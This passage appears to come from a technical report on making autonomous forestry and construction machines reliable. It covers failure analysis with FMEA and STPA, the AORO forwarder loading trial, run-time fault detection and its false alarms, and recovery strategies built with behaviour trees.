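The product is the *risk priority number*, which runs from 1 to 125. An entry for AORO's loading stage might read as follows, with scores chosen for illustration:

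| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and function | Front camera and recognition software, which give the crane the log's position |
| Failure mode | The position is more than half a metre wrong |
| Cause | Poor image |
| Effect | The grapple closes beside the log, and the log stays on the ground |
| Severity | 2, since the owner loses one log |
| Probability | 4 |
| Difficulty of detection | 5, since no sensor measures whether the jaws hold anything |
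| Risk priority number | 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 |

The detection score is usually high when existing checks are unlikely to catch the problem. Sulaman and colleagues print the scale in reverse, which would give an easily detected fault a higher priority than a hidden one. Anyone comparing two analyses should check which way each scale runs.

Multiplying the scores can also rank failures misleadingly. Suppose the crane could strike a person whom no sensor would detect, with a severity of 5, a probability of 1 and a detection score of 5. The product is 25, which ranks this possible death below the lost log. Designers therefore have to consider severity on its own as well as the product.

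FMEA considers one cause at a time, so it tends to miss combinations. A camera error of 40 cm might still leave the log between the jaws, and so might the 24 cm error from a drifting crane sensor, but the two together might not. FMEA also starts from components that fail, which makes it easy to overlook hazards from software that works as specified. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), guidance from the German car industry's association, acknowledges that FMEA has limitations for software and that existing analyses can miss risks because nobody identified an operating condition or an interface. For a forwarder, an operating condition might be snow on the logs, and an interface might be the hand-over of a position from camera to crane.

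### Systems-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm to be avoided and works down to the commands that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas's STPA Handbook sets out four steps. Analysts first agree on the losses and hazards that matter. They then draw a control structure, a diagram showing who or what sends and receives each command and what feedback comes back. Next, they identify when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they work out how each of those cases could arise.

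A command can be unsafe in four ways. For a forwarder, take three hazards: the crane can injure a person (H1), the crane can drop its load (H2), and the machine can leave logs behind (H3). H3 is a loss of production, which the method allows analysts to include. The command "close grapple" then gives these entries:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The crane software does not close the grapple when it hangs over a log [H3] |
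| Provided | The crane software closes the grapple while a person's arm is between the jaws [H1] |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The crane software closes the grapple before it has reached the log [H3] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The crane software stops closing the grapple while the log is in the air [H1, H2] |

Each entry lists the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because the machine has to close its grapple to work, and doing so is usually harmless.

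The last step is to explain how an entry could occur. The crane software might close the grapple too early because the recorded position is 70 cm wrong and the grapple sends no feedback that would reveal the error. This can happen without any part breaking. The explanation also suggests adding feedback from the grapple, since the diagram of the control structure shows only a command going to it.

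An STPA control structure shows commands and feedback but not usually which parts are physically close together, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge. A hydraulic hose that rubs against the frame would be easier to find with FMEA. STPA also assumes the worst case and gives no probabilities, so designers cannot use it to estimate whether a log will be mislocated weekly or yearly. The last step, building scenarios, depends heavily on the analysts' skill. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it, partly because new users can get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

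The evidence on which method finds more is mixed. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost, though they developed and promote the method. Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system and got similar results. They studied only one system and had already published an STPA analysis of it, so some of what they learned may have carried over into the FMEA.

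STPA doesn't have to take much work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. For an autonomous forwarder, STPA makes sense for the task manager and the hand-overs between stages, and FMEA for the hydraulics, wiring and sensors.

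### The AORO trial

Designers can't tell from either method how often a failure will occur, so they need trials. La Hera and colleagues tested AORO on a circuit in a 40 by 30 metre area, where they laid out 24 logs by hand. The crane paused for a second above each log before gripping it, while two cameras photographed the grapple from different directions. The team used the photographs to measure how far the log's centre was from the grapple's ideal gripping point, with an error of at least ±2 cm.

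| Log | Distance from gripping point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 logs | 36 to 475 mm | Loaded |
| Log 3 | 743 mm | Not loaded |
| Log 4 | 684 mm | Not loaded |
| Log 17 | No measurement | The camera never detected it |

The camera therefore detected 23 logs, and the machine loaded 21. La Hera and colleagues attribute the failures with logs 3 and 4 to poor images, which led to wrong position estimates. To someone standing beside the machine, both would have looked like failures of the grapple or the crane. But in separate tests of 80 movements, the crane stopped on average 8 cm from where the software sent it, only about a ninth of the error for either log.

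These two errors mattered and the others did not because of the grapple's size. It opens to 140 cm, so its jaws reach about 70 cm to each side of the centre. A log 25 cm thick fits entirely between them only if its centre is within about 57 cm of the grapple's centre. Both failed attempts were outside this limit, and all 21 successful ones were inside it. The limit is approximate because an error along the log matters less than one across it. La Hera and colleagues compare their errors with the full 140 cm, which makes the margin look twice as large as it is.

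A perception error during the search caused a grip failure two stages later, after the machine had driven to the loading position. Both wrong positions were plausible enough to pass the task manager's validity check.

Poor images may not be the only cause of the errors. Of the 23 sideways errors, 19 have the same sign, and the average offset is about 23 cm. Random errors would fall on both sides about equally, so a misaligned camera or a biased sensor may have contributed. Subtracting the average offset would bring log 4 to within 48 cm of the gripping point, about as close as the worst log the machine did load. Log 3 would still be 53 cm away. Nobody has tested this correction, but it would cost far less than a new camera.

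Testing the components separately did not predict these errors. In its own test, the camera's error was about 30 cm at worst. Adding the crane's 8 cm gives 38 cm, but six of the 23 located logs were further off than that. The mean error for the located logs was 30 cm. The published mean of 289 mm is slightly too low because the total was divided by 24, although log 17 has no measurement. In the full trial, the vehicle also drove several metres between measuring and gripping, which the component tests did not include.

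The machine succeeded in 21 of 24 attempts, or 87.5%, but 24 attempts are too few to estimate the long-run success rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%, so the machine might leave anywhere from about 3 to 32 of every 100 logs on the ground. Kurinov and colleagues cite a grasp success rate of 82% for another real forwarder and a best result of 98.3% for grasp planning on a log loader.

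The interval also applies only to conditions like those of the trial, which La Hera and colleagues call idealised. All the logs were birch, each lay alone within reach of the path, and the recognition software had been trained on pictures from the same site. The researchers also had to lay the logs at an angle to the path, because the crane could not rotate its grapple to line up with them. In a real clear-cut, with mixed species in piles, the success rate could fall below 68%.

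### From one log to a whole job

The probability that a machine completes a series of stages is a product of conditional probabilities:

*P*(all succeed) = *P*(*S*₁) × *P*(*S*₂ | *S*₁) × *P*(*S*₃ | *S*₁, *S*₂) × …

Here *S*₁ means that stage 1 succeeds, and *P*(*S*₂ | *S*₁) is the probability that stage 2 succeeds given that stage 1 did. The conditions are necessary because stages are seldom independent. For example, a grapple's success rate with well-located logs may be very different from its rate with all logs.

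For AORO, the results divide into three factors:

- The camera detected 23 of 24 logs (0.958).
- The position was good enough for the grapple in 21 of those 23 cases (0.913).
- The crane gripped and loaded all 21 well-located logs (1.000).

The product is 0.875, the same as 21/24. The last factor suggests that a better grapple controller would have gained nothing in this trial, while better positions could have saved two logs. But that factor is less certain than it looks, because with 21 successes out of 21 the true rate could still be as low as 84%, and the line between good and bad positions comes from the results themselves.

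If the same machine made one attempt at each of 100 logs, it would load 87.5 on average. The chance of collecting every log would be 0.875¹⁰⁰, or less than two in a million. To have a 90% chance of collecting them all, the machine would need a success rate of 99.9% per log. Second attempts would make this target easier to reach, but few owners need every log.

If the machine misses a log, it resumes its search and the next log is unaffected. The loss is the value of the missed log or the cost of sending someone to fetch it. Losing its position is more serious and stops the job if the machine cannot recover it, because the vehicle needs its position to follow the trail and the crane needs it to find every later log.

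The difference is large even when the two problems are equally rare. A machine with a 1% chance of missing each log misses an average of one log in 100. If it instead has a 1% chance of losing its position before each log, and nobody comes to help, it misses an average of 37 logs in 100.

A missed grip can also stop a job if nothing changes before the next attempt. On the Canadian crane, an empty grip left the scene almost unchanged, so the fixed rule chose the same false target again. One trial ended after three empty attempts in a row, with only 62% of the logs cleared. On a pile of the same shape, one of the learned programs also aimed at the rack three times, but it returned to the logs each time and emptied the rack.

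### Boulders in hard and soft ground

Excavators that dig out single rocks have similar problems with perception. In *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators*, Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues (2025) trained a program in simulation to scoop up boulders with an ordinary digging bucket, then tested it on a 12-tonne excavator in 40 trials. An operator with about 300 hours of excavator experience did the same tasks for comparison.

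| Boulder and soil | Trials | Autonomous | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (about 0.4 m), soft | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Large (about 0.7 m), soft | 10 | 80% | 90% |
| Small, hard | 10 | 50% | 80% |
| Large, hard | 10 | 60% | 70% |
| All | 40 | 70% | 83% |

The overall difference is five boulders, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% intervals are about 53% to 83% for the machine and 67% to 93% for the operator. Each row has only ten trials, so the differences between rows are even less certain, although the failures give a plausible reason for the gap with small boulders in hard soil.

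Most of the machine's failures came from perception. Its camera and laser scanner sit on the cab, so the arm and bucket block their view just as the bucket reaches the rock. Small rocks can be completely hidden, and the software then loses track of them. The operator lost sight of them too, but remembered where they were. The sensors also could not measure the buried part of a rock.

Other failures were physical. In hard ground, rocks slid along the surface instead of entering the bucket, which also happened to the operator. In soft ground, soil filled the bucket and the rock fell out during the lift. When the excavator's upper body turned imprecisely, a large rock sometimes ended up wedged against the side of the bucket. An empty bucket can therefore have at least three causes, and digging deeper would address only one of them.

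Simulation had given little warning of these problems. The same program succeeded in 94% of simulated attempts with small rocks in hard soil, compared with 50% on the real machine. The simulation treated the soil as a simple resisting force, so soil could not build up in the bucket. Sideris and colleagues likewise never saw their grapple choke in simulation. Designers can use simulated trials to find some failures, but cannot rely on them to find every one.

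The 70% success rate in the boulder trials also excludes finding the boulder, the stage at which AORO lost log 17. Before each attempt, a person marked the target by selecting a few pixels on the rock in the camera image.

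## Detecting faults while the machine works

Analysis and trials don't reveal every failure in advance, so an autonomous machine has to detect many while it works. Every detection method compares a measurement with an expectation, which can be as simple as a fixed limit or as complex as a description of how the scene should look once the grapple has closed. Complex methods can recognise more kinds of fault, but they usually respond more slowly, and their mistakes are harder to predict.

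### Range limits and time limits

A range limit rejects readings that cannot be right. Many industrial sensors send a current of 4 milliamperes for their lowest reading and 20 for their highest, so the zero current from a cut cable falls outside the valid range. The software can check every reading as it arrives, so it detects the break within milliseconds.

A limit on how fast a reading may change works in a similar way. The software that Huemer and colleagues wrote for the ADAPT forklift discards a satellite position if the receiver reports too much uncertainty or if the position jumps by more than half a metre. At its top autonomous speed of 6 km/h, the forklift covers only 17 cm in a tenth of a second, so a sudden half-metre jump must be a measurement error. The rule does not catch a position that drifts by a centimetre per second, although the error reaches 60 cm after a minute. Range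 limits miss wrong values that are plausible, such as the two log positions that sent AORO's crane about 70 cm astray.

Time limits detect actions that never finish and messages that never arrive. A stuck stage goes unnoticed until its limit runs out, but limits on messages can be much shorter. AORO's recognition software produces 15 position estimates per second while a log is in view, so a gap in the estimates could mean either an empty trail or a loose camera connector. A heartbeat is a short message that a computer sends at fixed intervals, whether or not a log is in view. It would distinguish between the two causes if it also confirmed that new images were arriving, but it would not reveal mud on the lens.

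### Checking the result of a stage

A task can fail even when no part is faulty, so the machine also has to check whether each stage has achieved its intended result or is about to fail.

ADAPT checks its alignment just before the forks enter a pallet, when it can still back away without damage. Suppose the front of the pallet is a distance *x* ahead of the fork tips and *y* to one side, and the forklift's heading differs from the pallet's by an angle *e*. The sideways error relative to the forks is then

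*y*′ = *x* sin *e* + *y* cos *e*

If the pallet is 15 cm ahead and 4 cm to the side, and the heading is 3 degrees off, *y*′ is 4.8 cm, just inside the forks' 5 cm tolerance. The heading error uses up most of the 1 cm margin left by the sideways offset. It also matters more as the forks go in, because 3 degrees moves the far end of a 1.2-metre fork sideways by 6 cm. The controller therefore has separate limits for the sideways error and the heading error.

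These limits apply only over the last 20 cm before the pallet, because further away the forklift can still correct itself by steering and sliding the forks sideways. If either error exceeds its limit within that distance, the forklift aborts the pick-up and the task manager starts a recovery manoeuvre. The check cannot detect an error in the pallet's measured position, because a wrong position can make bad alignment look good. A laser scanner that measures the pallet at close range during the final approach reduces this risk.

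ADAPT's pressure check during unloading uses the lifting cylinder, which carries the weight of the forks and the pallet until the ground or truck bed takes over the load. The forklift enters the unloading position at a safe height, stops, and slowly lowers the forks. The software applies three rules to each pressure reading:

1. If the pressure is at or below an upper threshold, it records possible contact and adds one to a counter.
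2. If the pressure is above that threshold, it cancels the possible contact and resets the counter to zero.
3. If the counter exceeds its limit, or the pressure is below a lower threshold, it records definite contact.

For example, the pressure might be 80 bar with the pallet in the air, with thresholds of 50 and 30 bar, a counter limit of ten, and 50 readings per second. If a jolt reduces the pressure to 45 bar for a tenth of a second, the counter reaches about five and then returns to zero. If the pallet settles gently and the pressure stays at 45 bar, the eleventh low reading confirms contact after 0.2 seconds. A drop to 25 bar confirms it immediately. The forklift then raises the forks by half the height of the pallet so they can slide out.

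The same rules prevent the forks from pressing down on something unexpected. Huemer and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment to balance reliable operation against safety. But pressure alone does not show why the forks are no longer carrying the load. A pallet resting on a stone or a load sliding off the forks can give the same signal as a pallet on flat ground. If the pressure sensor failed and its reading fell to zero, the rules would indicate contact while the pallet was still in the air, so a range limit should reject such readings before the rules are applied.

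AORO cannot confirm a grip, because its grapple has no sensor for rotation or opening. According to La Hera and colleagues, the crane's maker does not offer such sensors because they are difficult to fit there.

However, AORO does have pressure sensors on its crane cylinders, which could serve as a rough scale. A fresh birch log of the size used in the trial, 2 metres long and 25 cm thick, weighs about 90 kg. If the crane holds it 5 metres from its base, and the lifting cylinder has a 10 cm piston and a 30 cm lever arm, the log raises the cylinder pressure by nearly 20 bar. The crane would have to pause before measuring this, because the load swings and the long arm vibrates. La Hera and colleagues do not describe such a test, but it would probably have detected both missed grips. It could not have detected log 17, which the crane never tried to lift. To detect that, the machine would need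 a separate count of the logs, such as the harvester's record of those it cut.

### Comparing sensors

If two sensors measure the same quantity and disagree, at least one is wrong, but the software cannot determine which. With three sensors, the software can usually reject the one that disagrees with the other two. A crane seldom has three sensors on a joint, but the software can also check sensors for different quantities against one another if it has a model of how those quantities are related.

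*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) describes a way to detect faults in engines while they run. A program predicts each sensor's reading from others at the same engine speed and torque, then compares the prediction error with the errors on healthy data. For example, an error of 10 bar is alarming if predictions on healthy data are typically off by 2 bar, but not if they are typically off by 8. The comparison also accounts for how much several learned models disagree, so the program requires a larger error to flag a fault when its predictions are uncertain.

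To identify the faulty sensor, the program replaces a suspected reading with an estimate based on speed, torque and one other sensor. It then uses the estimate to help predict the reading of a third sensor. If the prediction improves, the original reading was probably wrong. The program adds up these improvements over many operating points and selects the sensor with the largest total. The diagnosis therefore takes longer than a range check, which needs only one reading.

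A vehicle can check its satellite position against the movement of its wheels. In replayed recordings, Huemer and colleagues estimated the position of the forklift ADAPT from its wheels and steering alone, and the error reached 37 cm over a 39-metre drive. After such a drive, the comparison could reveal a 2-metre error in the satellite position, but not a 20 cm one. The check works much better when the forklift stands still, because the wheels are not turning and even a satellite position that drifts by a centimetre per second soon stands out.

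Comparing sensors fails when the same cause affects all of them. Two satellite antennas under the same trees may both lose accuracy, and a dark patch of bark may look like a gap between logs in the images from both cameras.

### Comparing a cylinder with a model

A calculation can take the place of the second sensor. A hydraulic cylinder is a tube with a piston inside, and oil entering at one end pushes the piston along. Suppose the piston has an area of 50 cm² and the valve lets in 0.5 litres of oil per second. The piston should then move at 500/50 = 10 cm per second. If it is already moving steadily at position *x*₀ when the clock starts, its predicted position in millimetres after *t* seconds is

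*x̂* = *x*₀ + 100*t*

The residual is the measured position minus the predicted one:

*r* = *x* − *x̂*

In a healthy cylinder the residual is small but rarely zero, because the sensor is noisy and the model is imperfect. Suppose the residual has a standard deviation of 2 mm. The designers set a threshold of 6 mm in either direction and take ten readings per second. The software raises an alarm after five readings in a row beyond the threshold, a number called the persistence count.

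Now suppose a worn piston seal lets 0.01 litres per second leak from the high-pressure side to the other. The piston loses 2 mm of travel every second. Leaving out the noise, and with *x*₀ = 0, the readings are as follows:

| Time | Predicted position | Measured position | Residual | Readings in a row beyond 6 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 100 mm | 98 mm | −2 mm | 0 |
| 2.0 s | 200 mm | 196 mm | −4 mm | 0 |
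| 3.0 s | 300 mm | 294 mm | −6 mm | 0 |
| 3.1 s | 310 mm | 303.8 mm | −6.2 mm | 1 |
| 3.5 s | 350 mm | 343 mm | −7 mm | 5 (alarm) |

A leak half as large would produce a residual of only 5 mm by the end of a five-second stroke, so it would normally not raise an alarm. The software could still detect it by averaging the final residuals of many strokes. If the random errors are independent, the average over 100 strokes has a standard deviation of only 0.2 mm, so a steady 5 mm shortfall would be obvious, though only after a delay of 100 strokes.

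A drifting sensor is harder to detect this way. Suppose its reading rises by 1 mm per hour even when the piston is still. Each prediction starts from the measured position, so the measured and predicted values contain the same offset, and the residual stays close to zero all day. The software needs an independent reference position, such as the end stop that the piston touches when fully retracted. The sensor should read zero there, so its reading passes the 6 mm threshold after six hours. The software raises the alarm after five consecutive visits to the end stop give readings above the threshold.

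Drift can also affect a sensor's scale. If the sensor measures only 98% of the distance travelled, the residual after five seconds is −10 mm, the same as with the leak. A slower stroke makes it possible to tell the two faults apart. At half speed the stroke takes ten seconds, so the leak has twice as long to act and the residual grows to −20 mm. The residual from the scale error depends only on distance, so it stays at −10 mm.

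The residual can also have the opposite sign. In *Real-Time Detection and Classification of Internal Leakage in Hydraulic Cylinders Using LSTM*, Zarifi, Jamshidi and colleagues (2025) created leaks in a laboratory cylinder by opening a valve between its two chambers. The piston moved faster, because oil from one chamber added to the flow into the other, but it could not push as hard. A threshold set only for slow movement would have missed these leaks.

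The persistence count is necessary because of noise. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of healthy readings fall beyond three standard deviations. At ten readings per second, that is about 97 false alarms per hour of movement. Five such readings in a row would almost never occur by chance, and waiting for them adds only 0.4 seconds. But this calculation assumes that the readings are independent. If a heavy log slows the cylinder, every reading in the stroke is off in the same direction, and a persistence count does not prevent the false alarm.

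The model therefore has to be accurate under working conditions. A cylinder that responds to its valve with a lag of 0.1 seconds trails a model without that lag by 10 mm at full speed, which is enough for an alarm. Huemer and colleagues model most of ADAPT's cylinders with a lag:

*τ* d*v*/d*t* + *v* = *Ku*

Here *v* is the speed, *u* is the valve command, *τ* is the response time and *K* is a constant. The software uses this model to control the forks, but could also compute residuals from it. The model is less accurate when several cylinders move at once, because they share the pump's oil. A fault detector could use a wider threshold during those movements, or wait until only one cylinder is moving.

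Model comparison has worked on a real excavator boom. *Online Fault Identification of Digital Hydraulic Valves* (2018) describes a boom with many small on/off valves. The software calculated the flow through the valves using the pressure sensors already needed for control. When the measurements differed from the model, it calculated which valve had most likely jammed, and it identified jammed valves almost in real time while the boom worked. The model describes steady flow, so it is less suited to the first moments after a valve opens or closes.

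Published tests on forestry cranes are much harder to find. The closest seems to be *Detection of hydraulic cylinder leakage* (2016), a master's thesis on a laboratory crane. It compares a model-based estimate of the leak with an analysis of signal frequencies. Detection depended on the size of the leak, and the student still had to choose a threshold for the leak estimate.

### Learning what normal looks like

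The equations for a pump or a whole excavator are more complicated than those for one cylinder. Instead of relying on equations, a program can learn from recordings what normal operation looks like. One common program of this kind is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then reconstructs them. If it was trained only on recordings of normal operation, it usually reconstructs unusual readings badly, and the size of the error shows how abnormal they are.

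Learning from normal data is attractive because recorded faults are rare. *LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps* (2026) uses several months of readings from 52 signals, in which maintenance staff recorded only seven faults, each lasting hours or days. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) also trains its detector on normal behaviour because labelled fault data are scarce. These detectors can recognise a fault that nobody has seen before, but they may also flag healthy work that was missing from the training data. The pump data contain one sample per minute, which is fast enough for gradual wear but too slow for brief errors, since a forwarder could miss a log and drive off between two samples.

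A program trained on labelled faults can name a fault as well as detect it. Zarifi and colleagues trained a neural network on pressure recordings with no leak, a small leak and a large leak. It classified about 96% of the test samples correctly. It labelled 131 of 4,021 healthy samples (3.3%) as small leaks and 362 of 7,134 small-leak samples (5.1%) as healthy. The calculation took about 5 milliseconds per cycle, but the network can't classify anything until the cylinder moves, because the most useful information is in the pressure peaks when the cylinder changes direction.

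Results on a working machine depend heavily on what it is doing. Keller, Sciancalepore and Vacca (2023), in *Condition Monitoring of an Axial Piston Pump on a Mini Excavator*, fitted the pump of a Bobcat excavator with valve plates in different states of wear and damage. The valve plate directs oil in and out of the pump's cylinders. Most of the worn and damaged plates reduced the pump's efficiency by only about 1%, which was within measurement error on a test bench. The most heavily damaged plate reduced it by 11%.

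The best program classified the pump's condition with 100% accuracy when the excavator repeated fixed movements without an operator, and with 93.6% accuracy when an operator dug in loose soil. But when Keller and colleagues trained a program on the fixed movements and tested it on digging, accuracy fell below 60%. They recommend that mobile machines run a fixed diagnostic movement to check the pump. An autonomous machine could do this easily because its task manager can insert the movement between loads. This test would detect gradual wear, but not a sudden failure during a load, such as a burst hose.

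A detector can also allow for what the machine is doing at each moment. *Anomaly Detection and Fault Diagnosis Based on Action States for Excavators* (2026) divides an excavator's work into 27 states, because the boom, arm and bucket can each move one way, move the other way or stay still (3 × 3 × 3). The program learns normal pump readings for each state separately, so it does not compare the pressure during a boom lift with the pressure while the bucket opens. One version also takes the preceding states into account.

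That version achieved an average AUC of 0.89 across the sensor faults, meaning that a randomly chosen faulty sample gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen healthy one 89% of the time. AUC does not measure the number of false alarms, which depends on the threshold. A related method identified the correct cause among six control faults in 86.7% of cases. Dividing the work into states also reduced the computing time per sample from 8.68 to 0.75 microseconds.

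The developers simulated these excavator faults by fitting equations to data from a real Hyundai excavator with an empty bucket, then changing the equations' coefficients by 30% to 80%. They did not test smaller changes, which would be hard to distinguish from sensor noise. A loaded bucket raises the pump pressure sharply, so a detector trained only on this simulation could mistake ordinary digging for a fault. The Bobcat results are therefore better evidence of how learned detectors perform in practice, although they cover only one pump on one machine.

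### Asking a vision-language model

Pressure can show that the crane is carrying something but not whether it is a log or a root, which a picture can show. A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text, so it can judge whether a scene matches a written condition such as "the log is between the jaws".

Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics*, combined such a model, GPT-4o, with a behaviour tree on a tabletop robot. Before the job starts, the model checks the whole plan for problems. It then checks the conditions before and after each action, using images from two angles and a continually updated list of the objects' relative positions. In one example, the robot should put a peg into a hole but leaves it on top. After the action finishes, the model detects that the peg is not inside,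 and the behaviour tree runs the action again.

The system detected all 16 recorded failure cases, each repeated ten times. Checking only before the job detected five of the 16, because many failures arose later, for example when a person moved an object. The system raised no false alarms in 30 runs without failures, ten for each of the three tasks. With only 16 different failure cases and 30 failure-free runs, the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 79% for the detection rate and up to 12% for the false-alarm rate.

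Without images, the success rate was still 95%, because the model could rely on the list of object positions. Ahmad and colleagues note that this result assumes the list is correct. On a forwarder, a poor image could also introduce errors into the list.

The checks happen before and after an action, so the model would not detect a log slipping from the grapple until the crane had finished its swing. Ahmad and colleagues give no response times, but they report that checking during the job takes longer and costs more than checking only at the start. The method is therefore suitable for pauses between stages, such as after the grapple closes and before the crane lifts, but poorly suited to stopping a moving crane. AORO would also need a camera on its crane to use it.

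### Missed faults and false alarms

A lower detection threshold catches smaller faults sooner but causes more false alarms. For example, dust sometimes triggered ADAPT's obstacle detection on sunny days when nothing was in the way.

A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 loading cycles. The detector catches 95% of the faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy cycles. Over 100,000 cycles, the results are:

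| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

*P*(fault | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

More than nine in ten of these alarms will be false, so a supervisor may stop taking them seriously. If the false-alarm rate were instead the 3.3% that Zarifi and colleagues measured for healthy samples, and the detection rate stayed at 95%, only about 3% of the alarms would be real.

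The same detector would be far more useful for a common fault. AORO missed 2 of the 23 logs it tried to grip. If a detector with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate checked each grip, about 90% of its alarms would be real. To judge a detector, a designer therefore needs an estimate of how often the fault occurs as well as the detector's error rates.

A second check can make alarms for rare faults more useful. Suppose the machine runs another test with the same error rates after each alarm. The second test detects about 90 of the 95 real faults again and repeats only about 10 of the 999 false alarms, so around 90% of the remaining alarms are real. But the two tests together miss about 10 faults instead of 5. The calculation also holds only if the tests' errors are independent. If a heavy log caused the first false alarm, repeating the same measurement will probably cause another.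 Lifting the log again at a different speed, or checking a different sensor, would be a better second test.

The best threshold also depends on how much working time is lost to each kind of mistake. Suppose a false alarm loses 2 minutes and a missed fault loses 20. Over the 100,000 cycles, the original detector loses 1,998 minutes to false alarms and 100 to missed faults, or about 2,100 in total. A higher threshold that detects only 80% of faults but reduces false alarms to 0.1% loses about 200 minutes to false alarms and 400 to missed faults, or about 600 in total. If a missed fault instead ruins the pump and loses 500 minutes, the total is about 4,500 minutes for the original detector and about 10,200 with the higher threshold.

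A fault that could swing a loaded bucket into a truck's cab should be judged by the risk of injury, not by minutes of lost work. Designers may have to accept many more false alarms for such a movement, or keep the driver out of the bucket's reach so that a missed fault cannot injure anyone.

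## Recovering without a person

Recovery is what a machine does by itself to continue the job after it detects a fault or task failure. When a forwarder's grapple misses a log, for example, recovery can be anything from closing the grapple again to abandoning the log. The best response depends on the cause, which the machine often cannot determine. Designers therefore usually rank the options from least to most disruptive, and the machine tries them in that order.

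### The options in order of cost

| Option | Example on a forwarder | Causes it can deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the action | Open the grapple and close it again at the same position | A chance disturbance, such as a swinging grapple |
| Look again and repeat | Measure the log's position again, then grip | A poor image, or a log that has moved |
| Reposition | Drive a metre and approach the log from another angle | A blocked view, or a log at the edge of the crane's reach |
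| Use another method | Push a frozen log sideways to loosen it before gripping | Material that resists the usual movement |
| Skip and record | Leave the log and store its coordinates | A problem with one log |
| Replan the job | Take another route or collect the piles in a different order | A blocked trail, or ground too steep for loading |
| Continue with reduced ability | Drive more slowly after losing one of two cameras | A broken part that the job can partly do without |
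| Give up and call | Stop in a safe state and alert the supervisor | Everything else |

This order is approximate. A forwarder can skip a log in seconds, so it may make sense to skip the log before trying to reposition, but a forklift that has to deliver four pallets cannot simply leave one behind.

The time each option takes also depends on where the sensors are. When AORO's crane reaches for a log, the vehicle has already driven about 9 metres since its front camera last measured the log. To repeat the measurement, the vehicle would have to reverse those 9 metres and drive them again, which takes 28 seconds at 2.3 km/h, not counting the time to raise and lower the chassis. A camera on the crane could repeat the measurement without moving the vehicle.

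### Fallbacks and retry counters

In a behaviour tree, each option can be a branch under a fallback node. A retry decorator restarts its child after a failure, up to a fixed number of attempts. For a forwarder with a camera on its crane, the two might fit together like this:

- Fallback: deal with this log
  - Retry, at most two attempts
    - Sequence: measure the log, move the crane over it, close the grapple, check the weight
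  - Sequence: drive a metre, then measure, grip and check as before
  - Sequence: return the empty crane to rest, record the log as missed
  - Stop and call the supervisor

Suppose the measured position of a log is 70 cm off. The jaws close without gripping it, the weight check fails, and the retry node starts again from the measurement. If the second attempt also fails, the fallback moves on to the branch that drives the forwarder a metre. If that fails too, the forwarder records the log as missed and continues. It calls the supervisor only if the crane cannot return to rest.

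The skip branch returns success, so the nodes above it receive the same result whether the log is in the bunk or on the ground. Only the record of missed logs shows the difference. The tree should also count misses in a row. If the machine misses 12.5% of logs, each independently, the chance that it misses three given logs in a row is about 1 in 500. Three misses in a row therefore suggest a fault in the machine, such as a drifting sensor, more than three difficult logs, and the forwarder should call the supervisor.

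When one retry loop sits inside another, the number of attempts multiplies. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) reproduces a tree from Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots. If the planner finds no path, the tree clears the stored obstacle map, in case it contains obstacles that are no longer there, and plans once more. The tree can also retry the whole navigation branch six times, for seven runs in total. If no path exists, the planner can therefore fail 14 times before the tree gives up. At ten seconds per attempt, the supervisor would receive no alert for over two minutes.

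### Keeping finished stages finished

A failure in one stage should not make a machine repeat earlier stages or make another machine start again. In Linde and colleagues' lunar simulation, a failure that reached the parallel node would make the tree library reinitialise both machines' subtrees. If the excavator failed to dig while the truck was halfway to the dumping site, the truck would have to plan its trip again.

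The decorator that turns "failure" into "running", called *FailureIsRunning*, prevents this.

Each machine also keeps track of its own progress. Its sequences have memory, and the shared blackboard stores the number of the grid cell where the excavator is digging, so a restarted planner continues with the same cell. The excavator's subtree starts by checking the bucket. If the excavator fails on its way to the truck, this check detects the material in the bucket after the restart, and the excavator unloads it instead of digging again. The check is more reliable than memory alone because the bucket may have lost its load in the meantime.

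A restart can make a real machine travel much farther. In one test of the forklift ADAPT, Huemer and colleagues had to intervene after it had loaded three of four pallets. ADAPT then started again from its home position to fetch the last one, which made its path much longer than in the other runs.

### The value of one retry

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt succeeds and *c* the share of failures that the machine detects. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails and the machine notices with probability (1 − *p*)*c*, and a second attempt then succeeds with probability *p*. The overall success rate is

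*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*

AORO loaded 87.5% of its logs without retries. If it detected every failure and retried once with the same success rate, it would load 98.4% (0.875 + 0.125 × 0.875). If it detected no failures, the rate would stay at 87.5%, because the machine would drive on without trying again. Kurinov and colleagues cite a real forwarder with an 82% grasp success rate, which one retry would raise to at most 96.8%.

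With a weight check, AORO would probably have noticed two of its three failures. That makes *c* two-thirds and the success rate 94.8%. Further retries would add little, because even an unlimited number gives only

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*c*) = 0.955

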